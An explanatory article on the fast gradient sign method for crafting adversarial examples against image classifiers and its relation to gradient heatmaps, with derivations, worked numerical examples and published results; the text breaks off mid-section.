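# The fast gradient sign method for adversarial examples and its use against explanation heatmaps

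## Classifiers, gradients and heatmaps: the background

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes a neural network misclassify an image by changing every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the network's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as a faster alternative to numerical search, and it remains one of the simplest ways to test how stable a classifier's predictions are. Researchers later used the same kind of step to attack heatmaps, the coloured overlays that mark which pixels a prediction depended on. Both uses depend on how a classifier computes its output and on a quantity derived from that computation, the gradient with respect to the image.

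### From pixels to a loss

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image of $h$ by $w$ pixels has $hw$ numbers, and a colour image has $3hw$, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) follows the common convention of scaling these values to run from 0 to 1.

The network passes the numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies an activation function. The most common choice is the ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(0,t)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, and $Z_k(x)$ stands for the logit of class $k$ on image $x$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

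$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{Z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)}}$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox". The probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the prediction is "cat". Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

Training needs a single number for how wrong the output is. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class $y$:

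$$L(x,y)=-\log p_y(x)=-Z_y(x)+\log\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)}$$

In the example, the loss is about 0.41 if the image shows a cat and about 2.41 if it shows a fox. The loss approaches zero as the correct class's probability approaches 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

### The input gradient

During training, the images are fixed. The training program computes the weight gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After training, we can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. This is the input gradient, $\nabla_x L(x,y)$, which has one entry for each pixel value. An entry of 0.5 means that raising the corresponding pixel value by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.005, provided the change is small enough for a straight-line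 approximation to hold.

Backpropagation computes the whole input gradient at once. A forward pass computes the logits and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits, which is $p_y-1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class $k$. It then applies the chain rule layer by layer towards the input. At a matrix multiplication, it multiplies the gradient by the transposed matrix. At a ReLU, it leaves the gradient unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive and sets it to zero if the input was negative. Ordinary training doesn't need the derivatives with respect to the pixels, so the only extra step is to continue the backward pass to the image.

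Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, however many pixels there are. Estimating it by slightly changing each value in turn would take a separate forward pass per value, which is 150,528 passes for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. This difference in computation is a large part of why most attacks and heatmaps use gradients.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

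An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong output. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong class, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

"Slightly" needs a measure. The perturbation $\delta$ is the difference between the changed image and the original, and the L-infinity norm measures it by its largest single entry:

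$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest value this norm may take. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A stored value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. The budget does not limit how many values change, and FGSM changes practically all of them.

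Other norms rank perturbations differently. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length. If every value of that 224-by-224 colour image moves by 8/255, the L2 norm is about 12. Switching a single grey-scale pixel from black to white gives an L2 norm of only 1, but also an L-infinity norm of 1, which is the maximum. A budget is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and the scale of the pixel values. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, give a budget of 8 for one of their attacks, which makes sense only as a number of levels out of 255.

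Goodfellow and colleagues justify the L-infinity norm by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond differently to two inputs that differ by less than that in every value. This argument does not cover the larger budgets common in practice, such as 8/255, which is eight times that limit. Those budgets are justified by the claim that people do not notice the change, or at least would not change their label because of it. Carlini and Wagner caution that no distance measure captures human perception perfectly, and they decline to say which is best.

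### How the method arose

Battista Biggio and others had demonstrated gradient-based attacks on machine-learning models by 2013. The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who looked for the smallest perturbation $r$, in the L2 norm, that would give an image a chosen wrong label $l$. That problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a compromise between size and success,

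$$c\,|r|+L(x+r,\,l),$$

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that builds up an estimate of curvature from successive gradients. The constant $c$ sets how much the size of the perturbation counts, and finding a good value meant solving the whole problem again for one $c$ after another.

It worked on every network they tried. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, an average distortion of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of several networks to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got about half of them right, so the direction of the change evidently mattered far more than its size.

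The search's computing time also mattered because Szegedy and colleagues had suggested making networks more robust by training them on adversarial examples, which requires generating new examples continually. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single step that adds $\epsilon$ times the sign of the loss gradient to every input value. As Carlini and Wagner point out, the method is designed for speed and does not find the smallest perturbation that works, so an FGSM failure at a given $\epsilon$ does not prove that the network is safe at that $\epsilon$.

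### What the attacker can see

Computing an input gradient requires knowing the network's architecture and weights. An attacker who knows these has white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Anyone testing their own model has white-box access and should normally use it.

An attacker with only black-box access to a model can still train a substitute network on the model's answers, compute gradients on the substitute, and try the resulting images on the model. This relies on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples for one network to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer on MNIST and got very uneven results. Examples built against a heavily regularised linear classifier caused an error rate of 48.1% on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Examples built against that two-layer network caused an error rate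 of only 6.6% on a similar one with 200 units per layer. The first set also had much larger perturbations (an average distortion of 0.14 against 0.058), which probably accounts for some of the gap. Because transfer is so uneven, a failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness.

### Heatmaps and other explanations

A heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, gives each input value a score for its importance to a prediction and displays the scores as colours over the image.

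The simplest version comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. If a class score were a linear function of the pixels, $w^\top x+b$, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the entries of the gradient of the class score. The simple gradient map keeps their absolute values:

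$$G_i(x)=\left|\frac{\partial Z_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $k$ is usually the predicted class. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. Ghorbani and colleagues also divide each score by the sum of all the scores, so that two maps differ only in the relative importance of their pixels.

These maps contain some information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest and reached an error rate of 46.4% with a network trained only on image labels. The winning entry, which was trained on object locations, had an error rate of 29.9%. But a map that locates the object doesn't necessarily show what the prediction depended on, since the network may well rely on the background.

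A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the image, and this causes a known failure. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network of one input, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient map gives the only input no importance at all, although that input accounts for the entire output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, to the actual image:

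$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the output being explained. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the score is $2\times 0.5=1$, the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, the integral is approximated by a sum, which takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. The choice of baseline affects the scores, because the factor $x_i-x'_i$ gives zero to any pixel that matches the baseline, such as a black pixel when the baseline is black.

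Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) defended integrated gradients by deriving the method from axioms, partly because they saw no experiment that could separate a bad explanation from a badly behaved model. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms. None of the axioms in the 2017 paper requires similar images to receive similar heatmaps.

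Several other methods recur in the literature on attacks:

- DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the difference in output back to the pixels.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, shares out the output score backwards through the layers while keeping the total constant.
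- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weights the activation grids of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score and adds them up into a coarse heatmap.
- Gradient × input multiplies each gradient entry by its pixel value, and guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at every ReLU on the way back; Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, include both among the six methods they attack.

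Influence functions explain a prediction by training examples instead of pixels. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how the loss on a test image $z_t$ would change if a training example $z_i$ counted slightly more in training:

$$I(z_i,z_t)=-\nabla_\theta L(z_t)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The theory assumes that this loss is strictly convex. Deep networks violate that assumption, but Koh and Liang found the estimates still informative.

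### What the attack and the heatmap have in common

FGSM starts from the gradient of the loss, and the simple gradient map starts from the gradient of a class score. Differentiating the cross-entropy formula shows how close the two are:

$$\nabla_x L(x,y)=-\nabla_x Z_y(x)+\sum_k p_k(x)\,\nabla_x Z_k(x)$$

The first term is the negative of the correct class's class-score gradient. The second is the probability-weighted average of all the class-score gradients, which brings in the competing classes. The same backward pass produces either gradient; only the starting values at the logits differ.

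The gradient map keeps the size of each gradient entry, while FGSM keeps only its sign. Take three pixels with gradient entries of 0.9, −0.02 and −0.3, ignoring the difference between loss and score. The gradient map has values of 0.9, 0.02 and 0.3, so the first pixel is bright and the second is nearly dark. FGSM uses only the signs, plus, minus and minus, and moves all three pixels by the full $\epsilon$. An FGSM perturbation therefore need not resemble the heatmap of the same image, since a pixel that is dark in the heatmap changes as much as the brightest one. The heatmap is also a function of the pixels, so an attacker can use a gradient-sign step to change the heatmap as well as the prediction.

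## Computing a one-step gradient-sign perturbation

Given a classifier, an image $x$ and its correct class $y$, the attacker wants the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss the most. Finding it exactly is too hard for a deep network, so FGSM replaces the loss with a linear approximation around $x$, whose maximum within the budget is given by a single formula.

### Deriving the step

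Write $g=\nabla_x L(x,y)$ for the input gradient. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta,y)\approx L(x,y)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The term $L(x,y)$ doesn't depend on $\delta$, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every $|\delta_i|$ at or below $\epsilon$. The constraint applies to each entry separately, so we can maximise each term on its own. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $\delta_i=+\epsilon$. If $g_i$ is negative, it is $\delta_i=-\epsilon$. In both cases the term contributes $\epsilon|g_i|$. If $g_i$ is zero, the choice makes no difference, and the usual convention $\mathrm{sign}(0)=0$ leaves that value alone. The perturbed image is therefore

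$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

and the predicted increase in the loss is

$$\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i=\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|=\epsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

The L1 norm, $\|g\|_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The sizes of these entries don't affect the perturbation, but they determine how much it should change the objective.

Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss*, prove that the signed step achieves the highest possible loss under an L-infinity budget, up to an error of order $\epsilon^2$. Halving a small $\epsilon$ therefore cuts the error to about a quarter. A tester can't determine from this result whether a budget such as 8/255 is small for a particular network.

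The formula also suggests that fooling a network with a smaller gradient norm should take a larger perturbation. Measurements by Finlay and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, support this only partly. For an ordinary 34-layer network, the largest L1 gradient norm on any test image was about 2,702, and the median perturbation that an iterated attack needed was 0.0023. Training with a penalty on the gradient norm lowered the norm to 605 and raised the median perturbation to 0.0052, as expected. But a network with an extra layer that compresses the logits took a larger perturbation to fool (0.0077) than the penalized network, despite its higher norm (1,308). Adding the penalty to that network lowered its norm to 341 without making it any harder to attack (0.0073).

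### Other norms give other steps

The sign comes from the L-infinity budget. Under an L2 budget, $\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon$, the entries compete with each other, because a large change to one pixel leaves less length for the rest. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that $g^\top\delta$ is at most $\|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, with equality only if $\delta$ points in the same direction as $g$. The best step is then the gradient itself, rescaled to length $\epsilon$:

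$$\delta=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

The predicted increase is $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, list this step as "fast grad. $L_2$", and many authors call it the fast gradient method, without "sign". The step changes pixels with large gradient entries a lot and the others very little. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) explains that under an L1 constraint, the best step applies the whole perturbation to the entry with the largest gradient.

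A formula from *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) covers all of these cases. For a budget in the $L_p$ norm, with $1/p+1/q=1$,

$$\delta_i=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{1/(p-1)}$$

At $p=2$ the exponent is 1, which gives the rescaled gradient. As $p$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards 0, so differences in size disappear and only the signs remain. As $p$ approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the perturbation concentrates on the gradient entry with the largest magnitude.

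### The procedure

To run the attack on one image:

1. Put the model in evaluation mode, which switches off the random parts of training such as dropout, and compute the logits with a forward pass.
2. Compute the loss from the logits and the label.
3. Run the backward pass as far as the input.
4. Take the sign of every entry.
5. Multiply by $\epsilon$.
6. Add the result to the image.
7. Clip every value to the valid range, for example 0 to 1.
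8. Classify the clipped image and compare the answer with the correct label.

Step 8 is necessary because a higher loss doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out. The loss can rise considerably while the correct class keeps the highest logit. It is also best to report results only on images the model originally classified correctly, or to report the clean error rate alongside the results, since otherwise the model's ordinary mistakes count as successes for the attack.

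Once the gradient is known, the attack needs only one more forward pass, to classify the new image. This takes so little computation that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio could run the attack at many perturbation budgets in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), using all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard that uses attacks needing much more computation, tests ImageNet models on a random sample of 5,000 of those images.

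Software usually processes images in batches. TensorFlow and PyTorch average the loss over each batch by default, as Redgrave (2023) notes in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini Batches May Be Detrimental to Adversarial Robustness*. Averaging over $N$ images divides every gradient entry by $N$, which doesn't change its sign unless the entry becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. For an L2 step, the tester should rescale each image's gradient separately, because a single norm for the whole batch would make all the images share one perturbation budget.

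Clipping can remove part of the perturbation. A pixel that is already black can't get darker, so a negative sign there has no effect. On MNIST, where most of each image is black background, many pixels stay unchanged for this reason, and the true gain is smaller than $\epsilon\|g\|_1$ even if the linear approximation is perfect. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) describes the same effect for random-noise attacks. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker can't make up for the clipped change elsewhere, because the clipped step already moves each pixel as far as the budget and the valid pixel range allow. Under an L2 budget, the attacker can use the length that clipping removes from one pixel to change others more.

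### Targeted and untargeted steps

The formula above is untargeted. To aim for a particular class $t$, the attacker computes the loss as if $t$ were the correct label and moves so as to lower it:

$$x'=x-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,t)\big)$$

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, describe this as one step of gradient descent on the loss for class $t$. Carlini and Wagner present FGSM only in this form, so a reader comparing formulas from different papers has to check the label as well as the sign. A mismatch is recognisable because a minus sign with the correct label makes the model more confident in the right answer and raises its accuracy on the perturbed images, while a plus sign with the target label moves the image away from the target.

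With two classes, the targeted and untargeted steps are identical, because lowering the probability of one class raises the other's. With many classes, they can lead to very different mistakes. Kurakin and colleagues observe in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that untargeted attacks on ImageNet can produce uninteresting errors, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. They therefore also target the class with the lowest predicted probability, which might cause a dog to be classified as an aeroplane. In the untargeted formula, $y$ is normally the correct label, although Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the model's prediction instead when testing with a single step.

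### Which pixel scale the budget refers to

For many models, preprocessing takes pixel values between 0 and 1, subtracts a mean $\mu$ and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, usually separately for each colour channel. A budget of $\epsilon$ on the original scale then becomes $\epsilon/\sigma$ on the standardised scale, and the valid range becomes $-\mu/\sigma$ to $(1-\mu)/\sigma$. Forgetting either conversion is a common source of wrong results.

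The red channel on ImageNet is commonly standardised with $\mu=0.485$ and $\sigma=0.229$, so a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, should become 0.137 after standardisation. A tester who adds 0.031 to the standardised values changes each red value by less than 2 levels out of 255 instead of 8, and the model will look more robust than it is. Clipping to the wrong range can make the model look less robust than it is. The standardised red channel should be clipped to about −2.12 and 2.25. Clipping it to 0 and 1 sets every darker-than-average value to the average and flattens the highlights, so the model may fail because of the clipping rather than the attack.

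Ma (2026), in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, handles this correctly in a test of models that predict the next day's gold price from chart images. Ma defines the budget on raw pixels between 0 and 1 and, for models with standardised inputs, converts both the budget and the clipping range. Treating the standardisation as the model's first layer and attacking the raw image is simpler. Both methods give the same signs, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change a gradient's sign. The direction of an L2 step does change if the channels have different standard deviations.

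The best-known budget in this literature is 0.007, used for the panda image described below. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that it corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network's conversion to real numbers. On a 0-to-1 scale, that step would be 1/255, or about 0.004. The official tutorial of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, introduces the method with this image and its 0.007. Anyone who copies the number into a test on pixels scaled from 0 to 1 is using a budget almost twice as large as the original.

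### A worked example

Take a logistic regression model, which has two classes and a single logit $z=w^\top x+b$. The probability of the positive class is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Let $w=(2,-1,3,-2)$, $b=0$ and $x=(0.6,0.4,0.5,0.5)$, and suppose the positive class is correct. The logit is

$$z=1.2-0.4+1.5-1.0=1.3$$

so the probability is 0.79 and the model is right. The gradient of the loss is $(p-1)w$, or about $-0.21\,w$. With $\epsilon=0.2$ the step looks like this:

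| Input value | Weight | Loss gradient | Step | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | −0.43 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | −1 | 0.21 | +0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −0.64 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 0.43 | +0.2 | 0.7 |

Every change lowers the logit. Together they lower it by $0.2\times(2+1+3+2)=1.6$, to −0.3, which reduces the probability to 0.43, so the model now predicts the wrong class. At $\epsilon=0.1$ the logit would fall only to 0.5, so the loss would rise but the prediction would stay correct. The prediction changes once $\epsilon$ exceeds $1.3/8=0.1625$.

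Changing each of the four values by plus or minus 0.2 gives 16 possible perturbations, and only this one makes the prediction wrong. Even reversing only the step on the second value, which has the smallest weight, leaves the logit at 0.1 and the prediction correct.

The loss rises from 0.24 to 0.85, an increase of 0.61, whereas the linear formula $\epsilon\|g\|_1$ predicts an increase of only 0.34. The formula gives too low a figure because it uses a constant slope, while the loss gets steeper as the model gets closer to being wrong. The perturbation is still the best one available within the limit $\epsilon$.

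An L2 step with the same $\epsilon$ of 0.2 moves the logit by only $0.2\times\|w\|_2\approx0.85$, which doesn't change the prediction. The comparison is unfair, because the signed step is twice as long, with an L2 length of 0.4. An L2 step of that length moves the logit by about 1.70, slightly more than the signed step, but it changes the third value by 0.28, which exceeds the L-infinity budget of 0.2.

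### Why many pixels make the step stronger

With four inputs the example needed a budget of more than 0.16, which would be plainly visible in an image. Real images need much less because they have many more inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues put the argument in terms of a linear score $w^\top x$ with $n$ weights of average absolute size $m$. The signed step moves the score by

$$\epsilon\|w\|_1=\epsilon\,m\,n$$

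which grows with the number of pixels, while no single pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

A linear model for MNIST images has $n=784$ inputs, one for each pixel in a 28 by 28 image. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.1 and $\epsilon=0.1$, each pixel contributes only 0.01 to the shift in the logit, but all 784 contributions have the same sign and add up to 7.84. If the signs of the changes are random instead, each pixel still changes by 0.1, but most of the contributions cancel. Their sum is zero on average, with a standard deviation of $0.01\times\sqrt{784}=0.28$. A model with a logit of 3 gives the correct class a probability of 95%. A typical random perturbation leaves that probability between 94% and 96%, while the signed step reduces it to less than 1%.

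If all the weights have the same size, the signed step moves the logit $\sqrt n$ times as far as a typical random step. This ratio is 28 for MNIST and about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. In general it is $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$, which is smaller if a few weights dominate. The ratio seems safer to rely on than the claim that the shift grows in proportion to $n$, which assumes that the average weight stays the same size as images get larger. If weights shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the shift grows only in proportion to $\sqrt n$, but the shrinkage does not affect the ratio.

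This also explains why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack in both training and testing. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits with a random $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ added to each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without the noise.

The dimension argument complicates comparisons between models with different input resolutions, because a larger input gives the attacker more values to change. *RobustBench* applies the same L-infinity budget of 4/255 to every ImageNet classifier, on the grounds that the budget limits each value independently. It acknowledges that the attacks' search spaces are not fully comparable and treats resolution as a design choice, like the architecture.

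### The 2014 results

The best-known demonstration in the 2014 paper is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled it correctly, but after an FGSM step with $\epsilon=0.007$ it labelled the image a gibbon with high confidence. To a human viewer the two pictures look the same. This is a single image and says nothing about how often the attack succeeds. The error rates that Goodfellow and colleagues reported come from smaller datasets:

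| Model | Data | Budget | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% (1.6% on clean images) | not given |
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
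| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. An RBF (radial basis function) network responds strongly only to inputs close to patterns it has learned, which is why its confidence was so low on the inputs it misclassified. Combining several models helped little, as an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack used the gradient of the whole ensemble.

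These budgets are large by current standards. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the full range, about eight times the 8/255 common in later work, and the change is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it because MNIST pixels are almost all either ink or no ink, so a change of 0.25 shouldn't turn one into the other, and people read the altered digits without difficulty. That defence is reasonable for digits but doesn't apply to photographs. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it isn't directly comparable to a change in pixel levels. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures show that the classifiers made mistakes no person would make, but only the panda example supports the claim that the change can be invisible.

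Two years later, Kurakin and colleagues reported systematic figures for ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. FGSM raised the network's error rate from a little over 20% on clean images to about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 levels out of 255. The network still labeled about a third of the attacked images correctly.

### Where the step is exact and where it is approximate

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation in the whole budget. With labels $y=\pm1$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-y(w^\top x+b)})$, which rises whenever $y(w^\top x+b)$ falls. Maximising the loss therefore means minimising a linear function, and for a linear function the signed step is the exact solution. The gradient gets longer or shorter from one point to another, but its signs never change. The lowest value that $y(w^\top x+b)$ can reach, before clipping, is

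$$y(w^\top x+b)-\epsilon\|w\|_1$$

which in the worked example is $1.3-1.6=-0.3$. If this number is positive, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction. The 99% error rate on 3s and 7s is thus the true worst case for that model at that budget, and no cleverer attack could have raised it.

This guarantee does not hold for a linear model with three or more classes. Its loss gradient combines the weight vectors of all the classes in proportions that depend on their current probabilities, and those probabilities change as the image changes. The single step may therefore combine directions toward several wrong classes and fail, even when a step toward just one of them would have worked. For a linear model, the remedy is to take the signed step that most increases $Z_k-Z_y$ for each wrong class $k$, and check whether any of these steps succeeds.

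In a deep network, the weights of the linear approximation depend on the image. A ReLU network behaves linearly as long as the same ReLUs stay active, and the gradient at $x$ describes only the region around $x$ where they do. A step that changes every pixel can switch many ReLUs on or off, and after that the signs computed at $x$ may no longer be the best ones.

The ImageNet results suggest that this happens in practice. Kurakin and colleagues also tested the one-step attack towards the least likely class on an ordinary ImageNet network. It reduced accuracy from 78.4% to 27.2% at a budget of 8 levels, but only to 29.5% at 16. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so the strongest possible attack would do at least as well at 16 levels as at 8. The one-step attack therefore missed some adversarial examples within its budget at 16 levels.

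## Choosing the loss: why cross-entropy works and when it fails

FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so the choice of loss matters only if it changes the direction in which some pixel moves. A useful loss has to compare the correct class with the other classes, because a change to the image that lowers the correct class's logit may lower the others just as much, leaving the prediction unchanged. Cross-entropy makes this comparison and gives good directions for most models. But when the logits are very far apart or very close together, it can give bad directions, and a one-step test then makes the model look more robust than it is.

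### From the logits to the pixels

In the cross-entropy loss, $-Z_y+\log\sum_j e^{Z_j}$, the derivative of the second term with respect to $Z_k$ is the probability $p_k$, and the first term adds $-1$ for the correct class. So

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Z_k}=p_k-\mathbf 1[k=y]$$

where $\mathbf 1[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. In vector form this is the probabilities minus the "one-hot" label, a list with a single 1 in the position of the correct class. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, call this vector the error signal. The rest of the input gradient comes from the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel, which doesn't depend on the loss.

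By the chain rule, the input gradient is the sum of the logits' gradients, each multiplied by its entry in the error signal. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the correct class's entry, $-(1-p_y)$, is minus the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities. We can therefore pair each wrong class with the correct one and get

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{k\neq y}p_k\,\nabla_x\,(Z_k-Z_y)$$

Each term in the cross-entropy gradient points in the direction that raises one wrong class's logit relative to the correct one, weighted by the probability the model currently gives that wrong class. The step therefore lowers the correct logit relative to the others, with the most weight on the wrong classes that already have the highest probabilities.

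Take the classifier with the classes "cat", "dog" and "fox" again, now with logits of 4, 2 and 1 for an image of a cat. The probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the gradient with respect to the logits is

$$(-0.156,\ 0.114,\ 0.042)$$

Dog gets 73% of the weight and fox 27%. The ratio between them is $e^{2-1}\approx2.7$, because each extra unit of logit multiplies a class's probability by $e$.

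The logarithm in the loss does not affect the signs of the perturbation. Minimising $p_y$ would give the same signs, since its gradient is the gradient of $L$ multiplied by $-p_y$. Maximising any other function that always rises when the loss rises would also give the same signs.

### When the signs differ from those of the margin

With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient has a single term, $p_k\,\nabla_x(Z_k-Z_y)$. Because $p_k$ is positive, this term has the same signs as the gradient of the logit difference. With three or more classes, the terms can have opposite signs at a pixel, so a single step can fail even on a linear model.

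Suppose the cat image has only two pixels and the logits are linear functions of them. Relative to the cat logit, raising the first pixel by 1 raises the dog logit by 3 and leaves the fox logit unchanged, while raising the second by 1 raises dog by 1.5 and lowers fox by 5. The cross-entropy gradient is $0.114\times3\approx0.34$ for the first pixel and $0.114\times1.5-0.042\times5\approx-0.04$ for the second. The second gradient is negative because fox's steep slope more than makes up for its small weight.

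With a budget of 0.5, FGSM raises the first pixel and lowers the second. Cat's lead over dog shrinks from 2 to 1.25 and its lead over fox from 3 to 0.5, so the model still predicts "cat". Raising both pixels would have raised dog's score by $0.5\times(3+1.5)=2.25$ relative to cat's, enough to change the prediction to "dog".

Cross-entropy can still be a good choice because it spreads the weight across rival classes. This helps if the strongest rival is hard to reach and a weaker one isn't. At the starting image, the tester doesn't know whether that is the case.

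### A confident model still has a usable gradient

It is tempting to think that a model can defend itself by being very sure. When $p_y$ is close to 1, every weight in the sum is close to zero, and so is the input gradient. But the sign of a small number is as clear as the sign of a large one. Pulling out the common factor makes this explicit:

$$\nabla_x L=(1-p_y)\sum_{k\ne y}w_k\,\nabla_x(Z_k-Z_y),\qquad w_k=\frac{p_k}{1-p_y}$$

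The weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and depend only on how the wrong classes' logits compare with each other. Raising the cat logit from 4 to 14 makes the factor $1-p_y$ about 18,600 times smaller, but the weights stay at 73% for dog and 27% for fox. If the Jacobian is also unchanged, every gradient component keeps its sign and FGSM produces the same perturbation. An L2 step is also the same, because the attacker rescales the gradient to a fixed length.

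That argument relies on exact arithmetic. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and can't represent positive numbers below a certain size. The calculation therefore fails in stages as the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit grows.

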